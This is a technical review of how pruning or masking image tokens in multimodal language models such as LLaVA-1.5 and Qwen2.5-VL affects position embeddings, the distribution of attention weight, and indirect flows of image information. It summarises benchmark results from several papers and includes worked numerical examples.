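Keeping the original positions can improve results on one task and worsen them on another. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, reduced LLaVA-1.5's image tokens from 576 to 128 with a pruning method called OTPrune, then compared original positions with re-indexing. On RefCOCO's testA split, the pruned model scored 30.4% with original positions and 3.9% with re-indexing. On the perception part of MME, which asks about such things as the presence and number of objects, it scored 1325 with original positions and 1370 with re-indexing, while the intact model scored 1347.

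The table shows their main comparison on the 7-billion-parameter model, in which five methods each delete the same number of tokens. FastV, by Chen and colleagues, drops tokens after the first few layers of the language model. The other four delete them before the language model runs.

| Pruning method | MME, re-indexed | MME, original positions | RefCOCO, re-indexed | RefCOCO, original positions |
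|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 1240 | 1247 | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| DivPrune | 1364 | 1146 | 4.2% | 38.6% |
| CDPruner | 1340 | 1151 | 5.4% | 44.4% |
| OTPrune | 1370 | 1325 | 3.1% | 21.3% |
| ZOOPrune | 1368 | 1146 | 4.5% | 36.1% |

With three of the methods, keeping the original positions lowered the MME score by around 200 points. The 13-billion-parameter model's score fell even further under CDPruner, from 1312 with re-indexing to 699 with original positions. But under FastV, keeping the original positions did not lower either model's score.

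When Wang and colleagues tested FastV and CDPruner on TextVQA with 64 and 128 tokens left, re-indexing again gave higher accuracy in every case. The advantage was larger with CDPruner than with FastV, and larger with 64 tokens than with 128.

Keeping the original positions may not hurt newer models. InternVL3.5-8B, a more recent open model, did better with original positions than with re-indexing on most tasks when Wang and colleagues deleted 75% of its image tokens. Under DivPrune, for example, its RefCOCO accuracy was 65.7% with original positions and 18.0% with re-indexing, and its scores on the three other benchmarks were each a point or two higher with original positions. But the researchers did not report this model's results on MME or TextVQA, where keeping the original positions hurt LLaVA-1.5 most.

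#### Why would original positions hurt?

Wang and colleagues say that large gaps in the position numbering increase the distance between text and image tokens and so weaken attention to the image. They measured attention from text to the surviving image tokens on 1,000 TextVQA examples and found that it was higher with re-indexing in most layers.

The measurement supports a difference between the two numberings, but the word "increase" is misleading. Keeping the original positions doesn't put any two tokens further apart than in the intact model. In the first layer, where the remaining tokens' states are also unchanged, every attention score between them stays the same. Deletion reduces the image's total share of attention because fewer image tokens remain. Re-indexing moves those tokens closer to the question and seems to restore part of that share. It is itself a disturbance, but it may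 help on MME because it partly cancels this side effect of deletion.

The measured attention is better evidence than their theoretical argument, because the argument relies on the decay with distance that Barbero and colleagues dispute.

#### Different layers need different positions

RoPE rotates the queries and keys anew in every layer, so the position numbers can differ between layers. Wang and colleagues used this to find out in which layers the positions matter. They started with re-indexed positions in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B, switched one layer at a time to the original positions, and measured accuracy on 1,000 RefCOCO examples.

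Switching any one of the first six layers had little effect on accuracy. Switching layer 7 raised it by more than 400% relative to the re-indexed baseline. The gains from later layers fluctuated until about layer 21 and then nearly vanished. The absolute gains are smaller than these percentages suggest, since the baseline is so low that a 400% rise takes an accuracy of 5% to 25%. Even so, correcting the positions in a single layer recovered a good part of the lost grounding.

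With CDPruner, using the original positions in layers 7 to 21 and re-indexed positions in all other layers gave 45.1% on RefCOCO, slightly more than using original positions in every layer. It gave 1400 on MME, more than using either kind of position in every layer. Using original positions outside layers 7 to 21 therefore contributes little to the grounding benefit and seems to cause most of the drop on MME.

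The harm might come mainly from the earliest layers. FastV keeps all the image tokens in those layers, and it is the only method whose MME score did not fall when the remaining tokens kept their original positions. But the experiment re-indexed the early and late layers together, and OTPrune lost only 45 points, which shows that the choice of surviving tokens matters too. The range also varies between models. It is layers 8 to 13 of 40 in LLaVA-1.5 13B and layers 4 to 26 of 36 in InternVL3.5-8B.

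### Results that don't fit neatly

Lv, Shi and Fu (2026) found in *VPRune* that keeping the original positions helped on TextVQA, whereas Wang and colleagues had found the opposite. Their method gives a surviving patch with original index $q_i$ the position $N_{\text{prefix}} + q_i$, where $N_{\text{prefix}}$ is the number of tokens before the image. Text after the image starts at $N_{\text{prefix}} + N$, where $N$ is the original number of image tokens. With 30% of the tokens left, keeping the original positions improved scores on both TextVQA and GQA.

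Several things could explain the difference. Lv and colleagues used a different model, FastVLM-1.5B, which has only 256 image tokens and so leaves smaller gaps. Their step also puts the tokens back in their original order, which affects the causal mask as well as RoPE, so the improvement may have more to do with the order than with the gaps.

In *Reroute, Don't Remove*, Yang, Lo and Liu (2026) used FastV on LLaVA-1.5 7B and found that re-indexing ruined question answering as well as grounding, a result that is harder to explain.

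| Average image tokens per layer | Numbering | GQA | RefCOCO testA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 306 | Re-indexed | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| 306 | Original positions | 58.9% | 45.0% |
| 192 | Re-indexed | 40.8% | 1.9% |
| 192 | Original positions | 55.0% | 27.8% |

An average of 306 image tokens per layer corresponds to deleting half of them after layer 2. Chien and colleagues deleted half before the first layer and still got 60.43% on GQA with re-indexing. Wang and colleagues used FastV with fewer tokens left, and re-indexing instead of keeping the original positions lost them only 7 of more than 1,200 points on MME.

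The 5.3% on GQA looks more like broken output than poor vision, because many GQA questions have yes-or-no answers and a model that guessed sensibly should do much better. The result is also worse with lighter pruning, whereas the disturbance to positions should grow as more tokens are deleted. One possible cause is a mismatch between layers. Deletion at layer 2 leaves the original position numbers in the earlier layers' caches, so an answer token numbered to follow the re-indexed sequence would come before the question in those layers. Yang and colleagues don't explain the GQA figures, so this is only a guess. Whatever the cause, they made a sensible choice in keeping the original positions for every pruning method they compared, so that numbering problems wouldn't affect the comparison of which tokens to keep.

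A linear mapping can also spread the surviving tokens' positions across the whole original range, instead of re-indexing them or keeping their original positions. *Nüwa* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied this to VisionZip, a pruning method that normally re-indexes. With 128 tokens left, accuracy on RefCOCO's test set rose from 4.49% to 21.39%, against 58.30% for the intact model, while GQA rose by 0.9 points and VQAv2 fell by 1.3. With 64 tokens, the RefCOCO gain was smaller, from 4.04% to 11.57%.

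Stretching places each patch only roughly where it belongs, so the large gain for VisionZip suggests that rough positions are much better than compressed ones. Huang and colleagues did not test VisionZip with the exact original positions. They did stretch the positions in FastV, which already keeps the originals, and its accuracy rose from 10.34% to 13.41%, which they attribute to a more complete spatial frame. Accuracy should have fallen if exact positions were always best, but a gain of three points in one model is weak evidence that they aren't.

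#### Training can change which numbering works better

All of these studies apply a numbering to a model trained on complete images. In *Efficient Video Sampling* (Bagrov, Khvedchenia and colleagues, 2025), some models also had a chance to adapt. The method deletes patches that hardly change from one video frame to the next. The paper compares the numberings with 75% of the tokens deleted, using a Qwen2.5 7B language model on nine combinations of video benchmark and frame count.

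Without further training, re-indexing was ahead in six of the nine cases. After a short round of training on pruned videos, original positions were ahead in seven. The differences were at most 1.2 percentage points, and the benchmarks tested question answering, where position numbers matter least. Even so, the change suggests that gaps in the position numbers are a disadvantage partly because the model is unfamiliar with them. Engineers can retrain the model to address this, but retraining doesn't suit researchers who want to know how an existing model uses an image, because it would change the model they are studying.

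### Models with separate row and column positions

From Qwen2-VL onwards, the Qwen-VL family of open models uses multi-axis RoPE, which Qwen calls M-RoPE. It splits the rotary dimensions into groups for time, height and width, as *FocusUI* (2026) describes. An image token has a position on each axis, $(t, h, w)$, and each group of dimensions rotates according to the position on its axis. A text token has the same position on all three axes, so between two text tokens M-RoPE works like ordinary RoPE.

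Suppose a system prompt ends at position 9 and is followed by a still image with a 24 by 24 grid of tokens. In Qwen2-VL's standard scheme, all the image tokens have time position 10, and their row and column positions run from 10 to 33. The text after the image starts one above the highest position on any axis, at 34. The image therefore moves the text on by 24 positions, even though it contains 576 tokens. With one-dimensional numbering, the text would start at 586.

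Deleting the whole image and re-indexing would therefore bring the question only 24 places closer to the system prompt. For a pair that turns by 0.01 radians per position, the rotation would change by 0.24 radians, compared with 5.76 in LLaVA-1.5. Any effect of moving the question should usually be smaller here than in LLaVA-1.5, although the fastest pairs would still turn several times.

When only some patches are deleted, each remaining patch stays at the right place in the grid if it keeps its row and column numbers. A script that numbers the remaining patches consecutively, as though they were words, discards their grid positions. With 288 patches left, it would also put the question 288 places after the start of the image instead of 24. Re-indexing would therefore move the question further from the system prompt here, whereas in LLaVA-1.5 it moves the question closer. Printing the position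 numbers for a short example before running an experiment on such a model would show which numbering the script uses.

Separate row and column axes don't seem to protect grounding from deletion. *FocusUI* reports that models' accuracy at locating buttons and other elements in screenshots falls sharply after pruning, and attributes the fall to the jumps that deletion leaves in the row and column numbers. Comparing pruned and unpruned runs can't establish that cause by itself, because pruning also removes part of the screenshot.

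Results from Yang and colleagues are consistent with this but do not establish the cause. They pruned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with FastV, keeping the original positions. With two-thirds of its image tokens removed, the model retained 53.7% of its normal accuracy across the RefCOCO family of datasets, compared with 45.5% for LLaVA-1.5 in their tests. With 77.8% removed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B retained 21.9% and LLaVA-1.5 retained 19.8%.

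## Where the attention weight goes

Deleting or masking image tokens shifts their attention weight to the remaining tokens, even when those tokens keep their original positions.

### One factor for every surviving token

Let $p$ be the attention mass that query $i$ gives to the set $D$ of removed tokens, and let $Z$ be the sum of all its exponentiated scores. The terms for $D$ add up to $pZ$. Without them the sum is $(1-p)Z$, and the weight on a surviving token $j$ becomes

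$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{(1-p)Z} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-p}.$$

All remaining weights grow by the same factor, so their ratios stay the same. The factor is 1.11 when $p$ is 0.1, 2 when $p$ is 0.5 and 10 when $p$ is 0.9. Since $p$ differs between queries, heads and layers, the same deletion can leave the remaining weights in one head almost unchanged and multiply those in another by ten. The formula gives the direct effect at a single layer. In later layers, the scores also change because the tokens' states have changed.

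Some code sets the chosen weights to zero after the softmax instead. The other weights then stay as they were and sum to $1-p$. If $\bar v_D$ is the weighted average of the removed tokens' values and $o$ the intact output, the two results are

$$o_{\text{zeroed}} = o - p\,\bar v_D, \qquad o_{\text{masked}} = \frac{o - p\,\bar v_D}{1-p}.$$

Zeroing subtracts what the tokens contributed. Masking subtracts it and then enlarges the rest, so that the total change is

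$$o_{\text{masked}} - o = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\big(o - \bar v_D\big).$$

In *VisiPruner*, Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used zeroing to find the image tokens that matter most to LLaVA-1.5. They zeroed one token's attention weight at a time and measured how much the attention output of the last prompt token changed. The change depends on the token's weight times its value, so a token with high attention but a tiny value ranks low. Pruning by this measure in the middle layers gave 61.3% on GQA, against 60.3% for pruning by the last token's attention. On MM-Vet, a benchmark with longer answers, the scores were 31.9 and 25.4. However, the measure ignores the renormalisation that occurs once the low-ranked tokens are removed.

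### A worked example with four tokens

Suppose a query can attend to four tokens, whose values are single numbers.

| Token | Exponentiated score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Image A | 3 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Image B | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Text | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |

The intact output is $0.4 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.6$. Removing both image tokens gives a different output under each intervention.

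| Intervention on both image tokens | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking or deletion | $(4 \times 0 + 2 \times 1)/6$ | 0.33 |
| Zeroing after the softmax | $(4 \times 0 + 2 \times 1)/10$ | 0.20 |
| Zero vectors (score 0, value 0) | $(4 \times 0 + 2 \times 0 + 2 \times 1)/8$ | 0.25 |
| Generic vectors (exponentiated score 2, value 1) | $(4 \times 0 + 4 \times 1 + 2 \times 1)/10$ | 0.60 |

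Masking reduces the total from 10 to 6, which raises the text token's weight from 0.20 to 0.33. Zeroing after the softmax keeps the total at 10, so the text token's weight stays at 0.20 and the remaining tokens don't receive the missing 0.40.

Zero vectors fall between the two because a score of 0 still gets some attention weight. Since $e^0 = 1$, each zero vector adds 1 to the total and takes an eighth of the weight, but contributes nothing to the output. This applies only to the first layer, because in later layers the overwritten slots pick up content from other tokens.

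The exponentiated scores of the generic vectors happen to sum to 4, as those of the original image tokens did, so the system and text tokens keep the same weights. The output falls only because the image slots now supply a value of 1, down from an average of 3.5. A different sum would have changed those weights too.

### Separating lost content from changed mixing

In *CAR*, Jiang and colleagues write the attention output as a mixture of two averages. Let $\sigma$ be the query's attention mass on the image. Dividing each image token's weight by $\sigma$, and each other token's weight by $1-\sigma$, gives weights that sum to one within each group. The output is then

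$$o = \sigma\,\bar v_{\text{img}} + (1-\sigma)\,\bar v_{\text{txt}},$$

where $\bar v_{\text{img}}$ is the average value of the image tokens under those weights and $\bar v_{\text{txt}}$ the average for everything else, including the system prompt. In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.4, the image average is 3.5 and the text average is 1/3, which gives 1.4 + 0.2.

Deleting some of the image tokens changes the mass to $\sigma'$ and the image average to $\bar v_S$, the average over the surviving image tokens. The text average stays the same, because renormalisation multiplies all the text weights by one factor. Subtracting the intact output from the new one gives

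$$o' - o = \underbrace{\sigma\,(\bar v_S - \bar v_{\text{img}})}_{\text{lost content}} + \underbrace{(\sigma' - \sigma)(\bar v_S - \bar v_{\text{txt}})}_{\text{changed mixing}}.$$

Deleting image token A lowers the output from 1.6 to 0.57. The image average falls from 3.5 to 2, which lowers the output by $0.4 \times 1.5 = 0.60$. The image's mass falls from 0.4 to 1/7, which lowers the output by another 0.43. Deleting token B lowers the output only to 1.56, because the content term (+0.20) and the mixing term (−0.24) nearly cancel.

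The split assumes that the text tokens' scores and values stay fixed, which holds exactly only in the first layer and with the original positions. It also depends on the order of the steps. Changing the mass first and the content second gives the same total drop of 1.03 for token A, but assigns 0.81 of it to mixing instead of 0.43. Removing the whole image leaves no image tokens to average, so the equation cannot divide the damage.

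Jiang and colleagues measured both terms in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on grounding tasks, with 9.9% of the image tokens left. In layers 13 to 19, where text attends most to the image, lost content came to 17.2% of the intact output's squared length and changed mixing to 13.6%. The shift in attention was therefore nearly as large as the loss of visual information in this test.

The image's share of the text's attention in these layers fell to between 51% and 64% of its former value with every selection method, including random choice. This is a smaller drop than the number of missing tokens would suggest. If a query had half its weight on the image and a random 90% of the image tokens were removed, it would typically have about 9% of its weight left there, under a fifth of the original share. The average may include heads that attend almost only to the image, whose share would fall little. The states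 reaching layer 13 could also have changed over the previous twelve layers.

### Sinks take most of the freed weight

Wang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, measured attention in LLaVA-1.5 7B on TextVQA before and after pruning. The image's share fell from 61% to 18%, while the system prompt's share rose from 35% to 68% and the user instruction's from 4% to 14%. About three quarters of the freed weight therefore went to the system prompt, which contains no information about the image or the question.

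For a single query, renormalisation alone would have multiplied both text shares by the same factor. The measured factors are 1.9 for the system prompt and 3.5 for the instruction. Changed scores in later layers or averaging over many heads can produce such a difference.

The system prompt receives so much attention weight because it contains attention sinks. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) traces these sinks to the softmax in text-only models. A head's weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant, so the weight has to go somewhere. It usually goes to the first token because the causal mask lets every later token attend to it.

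To test this, they trained two otherwise identical versions of GPT-2, one of them with an extra 1 in the softmax denominator:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_u e^{s_{iu}}}.$$

The first token received 46% of all attention with the ordinary softmax and 4% with the altered one, and the change did not hurt performance. The extra 1 in the altered softmax's denominator has the same effect as adding a token with score 0 and value 0. Overwriting image tokens with zero vectors, as in the example above, therefore adds artificial sinks to the first layer.

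Image tokens can also be sinks. Fan and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5's early layers, the same patches drew the most attention whatever the question, and their value vectors were unusually small. When they removed these visual sinks in one example, the sinks in the system prompt gained 0.0505 of the attention weight, or 95% of the 0.0534 that the visual sinks had held.

Renormalisation can explain this result without any special link between visual and textual sinks. Each surviving token gains weight in proportion to the weight it already has, so a group that gains 95% of the freed weight must have held 95% of the remaining weight, or about 90% of the original total.

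#### When removing a sink matters

A sink contributes little to the output but keeps the other tokens' weights small. If its value is close to zero, removing it multiplies the output by about $1/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the sink's attention weight. In the four-token example, the system token has a value of 0 and a weight of 0.4, so deleting it raises the output from 1.6 to 2.67. Deleting a sink that holds 90% of the weight would make the head add a vector about ten times its usual size to the residual stream.

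Removing a sink is much safer when it holds little weight or when a larger sink remains. For the visual sinks in the example from *VisiPruner*, $p$ is 0.0534, so the remaining weights grow by only 5.6%. This fits the paper's finding that masking the 10% of image tokens with the most attention in layers 1 and 2 left LLaVA-1.5 7B at 62.0% on GQA, the same as the intact model.

Masking the whole image in layer 1 lowered the average over four benchmarks and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 from 72.6 to 65.2. Masking it in layers 2 to 7 lowered the average only to 72.1, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the system prompt can take over as the attention sink from layer 2 onwards.

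They also tried keeping the attention weight on the image while discarding most of the image's content. After the softmax, they moved each text token's total weight on the image onto a single image token. This left the text tokens' weights on one another and on the system prompt unchanged, but only one image patch could supply a value. The table shows the results on GQA for LLaVA-1.5 7B, which scores 61.95% without the intervention.

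| Layers affected | Text blocked from the image | Weight moved to one image token |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 57.41% | 61.98% |
| 1–7 | 57.18% | 61.51% |
| 9–15 | 51.73% | 49.42% |

In the early layers, one patch was enough, and it hardly mattered which one. Four different choices for layers 1 and 2 all gave between 61.5% and 62.0%, so the 4.5 points lost by blocking those layers can't be due to missing detail from particular patches. In layers 9 to 15, preserving the attention weight didn't help, so there the text depends on the content of specific patches.

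The early-layer result does not quite prove that renormalisation caused the damage, because the single patch both absorbs attention and supplies a typical image value, and the model could need either. The paper reports that image and text values differ markedly in the first layer, so the image value may matter. Zeroing the image attention weights after the softmax would separate these two explanations, because it leaves the text weights unchanged and supplies no image value.

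### Putting the weight back

Engineers have tried to reverse the loss of attention by adding a bias to the scores of the remaining image tokens. If the remaining tokens accounted for a fraction $\rho$ of the sum of exponentiated scores over the whole image, adding $\log(1/\rho)$ to each of their scores restores that sum exactly, and so restores the image's original attention mass.

A pruned model can't calculate $\rho$ from tokens it no longer has. Jiang and colleagues replace it with the fraction of tokens kept, $n/N$, which gives the bias $\log(N/n)$. This is right on average if all image tokens receive similar attention, but it can be far off in a particular case. In the example, token A has three quarters of the image's original exponentiated score, so the correct factor after deleting token B is 4/3. The rule instead doubles A's exponentiated score, which moves the output to 2.17, much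 further from 1.6 than the uncorrected 1.56.

Even so, the correction had a large effect on grounding. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on eight RefCOCO-type test sets and eight question-answering benchmarks, with about a tenth of its image tokens left. For question answering, the bias depends on how many discarded tokens each remaining token represents, up to a limit of $\log(N/n)$.

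| Choice of surviving tokens | Grounding, no bias | Grounding, with bias | Questions, no bias | Questions, with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.8 | 38.6 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Coverage of the image's features | 20.1 | 50.0 | 72.2 | 73.7 |
| Full *CAR* selection | 26.8 | 66.8 | 78.7 | 79.3 |
| Whole image | 85.5 | – | 84.9 | – |

For the best choice of tokens, the bias raised the grounding score by 40 points and the question-answering score by less than one. With the plain $\log(N/n)$ bias, the question-answering score fell slightly, to 78.3.

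#### Corrections for merged tokens

Some methods average the discarded tokens into the remaining ones instead of dropping them. Cho, Baek and colleagues (2026) corrected for this with a method called RESTORE in *Improving Visual Token Reduction via Rectifying Distortions for Efficient Multimodal LLM Inference*. When they reduced LLaVA-1.5's image tokens from 576 to 64, the image's share of attention fell under re-indexing. It fell further when the remaining tokens kept their original positions, and so their full distance from the question.

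Their method fills half of the 64 places with selected tokens and half with merged ones. It then adds

$$\log\big[s\,(2 - g(r))\big], \qquad g(r) = \frac{2}{d}\sum_{m=0}^{d/2-1}\cos(r\theta_m),$$

to a token's score, where $s$ is the number of original tokens it represents, $r$ its distance from the query and $g(r)$ the average cosine over the RoPE pairs. The table shows the average over eight question-answering benchmarks, as a percentage of the intact model's performance.

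| Treatment of the 64 tokens | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning only, re-indexed | 92.2% | 91.0% |
| Pruning only, original positions | 90.6% | 93.1% |
| With merging, re-indexed | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| With merging, original positions | 90.1% | 96.5% |

The correction helped when tokens kept their original positions and hurt when they were re-indexed, where Cho and colleagues say it gives the image too much attention. Counting merged tokens alone raised the score to 95.3%, which accounts for most of the 6.4-point gain in the last row. The distance term added the other 1.2 points, but its rationale is weaker because it relies on the disputed claim that attention decays with distance.

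Merging can also hurt grounding. When Jiang and colleagues added RESTORE's merging to the pruning method DivPrune, grounding accuracy fell from 22.0% to 13.1%. Adding RESTORE's correction raised it to 32.6%, but their own bias reached 44.4% without any merging. They blame the merged tokens, which mix features from distant parts of the image.

*ERA* shows why a merged token receives too little attention. If its key is the average of $m$ original keys, its score is the average of their scores. The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so the merged token gets at most $1/m$ of the group's combined exponentiated score. Merging tokens A and B from the example gives an exponentiated score of $\sqrt{3 \times 1} = 1.73$ instead of 4. Doubling it, since the token represents two, gives 3.46, which is closer but still too low.

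*ERA* uses a slightly smaller correction than this. It counts each absorbed token as between 0.3 and 1, depending on how concentrated the vision encoder's attention to it is in a few heads. In theory, the result can't exceed the group's original total. But the proof assumes that the merged key is the exact average of the original keys, while the method averages the embeddings before the language model normalises and rotates them.

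Wang and colleagues found that with 144 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens left, the correction reduced the average deviation from the intact model's attention from 23.0% to 8.2%. Accuracy relative to the intact model, averaged over TextVQA, POPE and GQA, rose modestly, by 0.5 points with 128 tokens left, 1.1 with 64 and 1.4 with 32. These are question-answering tasks, on which *CAR*'s bias also added little.

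### Does a successful correction identify the cause?

The uniform bias in *CAR* adds no visual information. It multiplies the attention weights of all surviving image tokens by the same factor, so their weighted average at that layer doesn't change. Grounding accuracy still rose from 26.8% to 66.8%. The surviving tokens must already have held enough information for the higher score, so missing content alone can't explain the full drop from 85.5% to 26.8%.

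The 40 points that the bias recovered were not necessarily lost because of renormalisation, since increasing attention to image tokens can also compensate for poorer image information. Jiang and colleagues cite PAI, a method that increases this attention in models with all their image tokens, to stop them relying too heavily on text. Some of the gain from the bias could come from the same effect. Applying the bias to the intact model as well would show how much it helps when there is no lost attention to restore.

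The gain also depends on which tokens are kept. Moving from simple coverage to the full *CAR* selection adds 6.7 points on grounding without the bias and 16.8 points with it. The effects of content and attention share therefore interact, so the damage can't be divided into a fixed part for each.

In *ERA*, applying the correction only in the first three layers of LLaVA-1.5 gave 57.02% on TextVQA, against 57.01% for all layers. If the harm came from a low image share in the middle layers, where text tokens draw on specific patches, leaving those layers uncorrected should have lowered the score. The correction may mainly stabilize the earliest layers, as the single-patch experiment in *VisiPruner* would suggest, but this is a guess because the differences on question answering are so small.

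The opposite experiment would give more direct evidence. A researcher could keep every image token and lower the image's attention share to the level found after pruning. For a query whose share should fall from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, this means subtracting

$$c = \log\frac{\sigma\,(1-\sigma')}{\sigma'\,(1-\sigma)}$$

from all its image scores. The positions and the image average at that layer stay the same. If grounding still collapses, the loss of attention share is enough to cause the collapse.

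A matching experiment would delete the tokens but restore the image's exact share of attention. A researcher can run the intact model first to find the correct bias for every query and head, which an engineer trying to save computation cannot do. For token A, lowering the share alone takes the output from 1.6 to 0.79, and deleting the token with the share restored takes it to 1.0. These two drops, 0.81 and 0.60, add up to more than the 1.03 drop from ordinary deletion, because a change in content matters less when the image has less weight.

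## How image information gets past an attention mask

Interventions on image tokens can change positions and attention shares as well as visual content. Attention masking can also fail to remove all the image information. If a researcher blocks only the answer tokens from attending to the image tokens, image information can still reach the answer through the question tokens, which still attend to the image.

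Image information can reach the answer indirectly, through the question tokens. Question tokens attend to the image tokens in early or middle layers, and the token that predicts the answer attends to the question tokens in a later layer. This can happen in any model that places the question after the image, as LLaVA-1.5 does.

### Which links a mask has to cut

In the attention diagram below, I stands for all the image tokens and Q for the question. R is a token between the question and the answer, such as the colon in "Answer:". L is the last token of the prompt, and the model uses its final state to predict the first word of the answer. The arrows point in the direction information moves.

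| Reading token | From I | From Q | From R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | I → Q | | |
| R | I → R | Q → R | |
| L | I → L | Q → L | R → L |

The diagram leaves out each token's link to itself, and the causal mask blocks the other empty cells. Information can get from I to L by four routes, and most masks close only some of them.

| Links cut in every layer | Routes still open |
|---|---|
| I → L | I → Q → L, I → R → L, I → Q → R → L |
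| I → Q | I → L, I → R → L |
| I → L and I → Q | I → R → L |
| I → L, I → Q and I → R | None |
| I → L, Q → L and R → L | None, but L can't read the question either |

Cutting all three links that leave I masks the image completely. This is the only option in the table that closes every route and still lets L attend to the question.

Masking only a few layers leaves even more routes open. Each step of a route has to happen in a later layer than the step before, because a token reads the states that other tokens had at the end of the previous layer. In a 32-layer model, L can read the image directly in any of the 32 layers, but the two steps of I → Q → L can happen in 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 different pairs of layers. If a mask blocks I → Q in layers 10 to 18, Q can still read the image in layer 9 and pass the information to L in layer 12.

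Generation adds more routes. Each new answer token can read the image, and every later answer token can read that token.

### Describing a picture through the question

Kaduri and colleagues introduced the comparison between blocking the answer and blocking the question in a 2024 preprint, which later appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR 2025. They asked InternVL2-76B, an open model with 76 billion parameters, to "describe the image" for 80 random photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. GPT-4 then listed the objects in the model's descriptions with and without the mask, and matched the two lists.

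The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of objects in the masked description that the normal one also names) and recall (the share of objects in the normal description that the masked one still names). In one example, the normal description named a pigeon, a bagel and a plastic spoon, and the masked one named only the pigeon. Precision was 1 and recall 1/3, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{1 + \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.5.$$

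GPT-4's judgements matched human raters' 95.7% of the time. Even so, interventions that hardly change the description receive scores of only about 0.8, because it is often unclear whether two phrases name the same object.

When the generated tokens could not attend to the image in any layer, the average F1 was 0.4, about half the practical maximum. The descriptions still named the main objects and got some spatial relations right, but they omitted some details and added false ones, such as a black cap on a Marine whose cap was white. This is strong evidence for the indirect route, because the generated tokens could get image information only from the prompt tokens that had attended to the image.

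Blocking the question tokens instead reduced F1 to 0, although the generated tokens could still attend to the image. The model refused to describe the picture or kept repeating "I'm sorry".

Kaduri and colleagues take the second result as confirmation that the question tokens are essential. That result is harder to interpret than the first because the tokens they blocked include the last prompt token, so the model had to start its answer without any image information. An answer that opens with "I'm sorry" will probably continue as a refusal even if the later tokens can attend to the image. A researcher could start the answer with "The image shows" and see whether the generated tokens' direct attention to the image is then enough for the model to name objects.

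#### What the question tokens hold

Another of their experiments gives a rough picture of what gets through. They ran the model on "describe the image", kept the states of the question tokens, discarded all the image tokens, and asked yes-or-no questions from MME, on which guessing would score about 50%.

| Type of question | Whole image | Question states only |
|---|---|---|
| Type of scene | 83.5% | 73.5% |
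| Artwork | 86.9% | 72.5% |
| Celebrity | 83.2% | 70.0% |
| Presence of an object | 98.3% | 56.7% |
| Position | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| Count | 81.7% | 46.7% |
| Colour | 86.7% | 46.7% |

The question states contained a lot of information about the type of scene and the identity of well-known people or paintings, but almost none about counts, colours or positions. However, the prompt was generic. If it had asked for the number of chairs, the question states might have contained that number.

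#### Which layers matter

Kaduri and colleagues also varied which layers they masked. In InternVL2-76B, masking the image from layer 40 onwards hardly changed the descriptions, whichever tokens they kept from attending to it. Scores rose steeply as they moved the start of the mask from layer 20 to layer 40. When they let the restricted tokens attend to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the total, F1 was between 0.75 and 0.81 in all three settings, including the one that restricted both question and answer tokens.

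Opening these layers therefore brought F1 from 0.4 back to nearly its normal level when only the answer was restricted. This suggests that details such as the bagel reach the answer directly from the image in the middle layers. The attention weights fit this explanation. Kaduri and colleagues examined 231 objects that the model left out under the full block on generated tokens. In the middle layers of the intact model, attention from the words for the object peaked within one image token of the object almost 73% of the time.

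LLaVA-1.5 7B showed the same pattern, but over a larger share of its layers, roughly 4 to 20 of 32.

### Why two answer-token experiments disagree

Two other studies blocked the last token from attending to the image on question-answering tasks. One concludes that the model reads objects directly from the image, and the other concludes that image information reaches the last token through the question.

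Neo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 7B about objects in 100 hand-picked images, with questions such as "What is on the bed?" They started the answer with "It is a" and blocked the last of these tokens from attending to chosen parts of the image. The table shows how much of the model's original performance remained.

| Layers with the block | Object's tokens and their neighbours | All other image tokens |
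|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5–14 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 11–20 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 15–24 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 21–31 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.82 |

They conclude that the model extracts object information directly from the object's tokens in the middle to late layers. The drop to 0.82 supports this, because the mask only stopped the last token from attending directly to those tokens. But when they blocked that attention in every layer, two thirds of the performance remained. The question tokens and the words "It" and "is" could still attend to the object's tokens and pass the object's identity to the last token. Replacing the same image tokens, which removes the object's content from all these routes, reduced performance much more.

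The table also shows that masking only ten layers can understate how much the last token relies on reading image tokens directly. The most harmful ten-layer mask caused a drop of 0.18, while masking all layers caused a drop of 0.33, so the last token can partly make up for a blocked read by reading the same tokens in other layers.

Basu and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the model might collect a summary of the picture in the last row of image tokens. Neo and colleagues tested this indirect route by blocking those tokens from reading the rest of the image. Performance stayed at 1.00 when they applied the block in each window of layers and in all layers together. The model therefore doesn't need the last row as a relay to answer these questions. The experiment doesn't test the question tokens, which could read every row of the image throughout.

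Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, did block the question tokens. They used four models from the LLaVA family, with LLaVA-1.5 13B as the main one, and six types of question from GQA. For each type they selected about 920 image-question pairs that most of the models answered correctly. They applied each mask to a window of nine layers and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer word,

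$$p_c = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100,$$

where $p_1$ is the probability before the intervention and $p_2$ the probability after it.

| Link cut | Effect on the answer's probability |
|---|---|
| Image → last token | Negligible for most question types |
| Question → last token | Falls by up to about 30%, in the middle layers |
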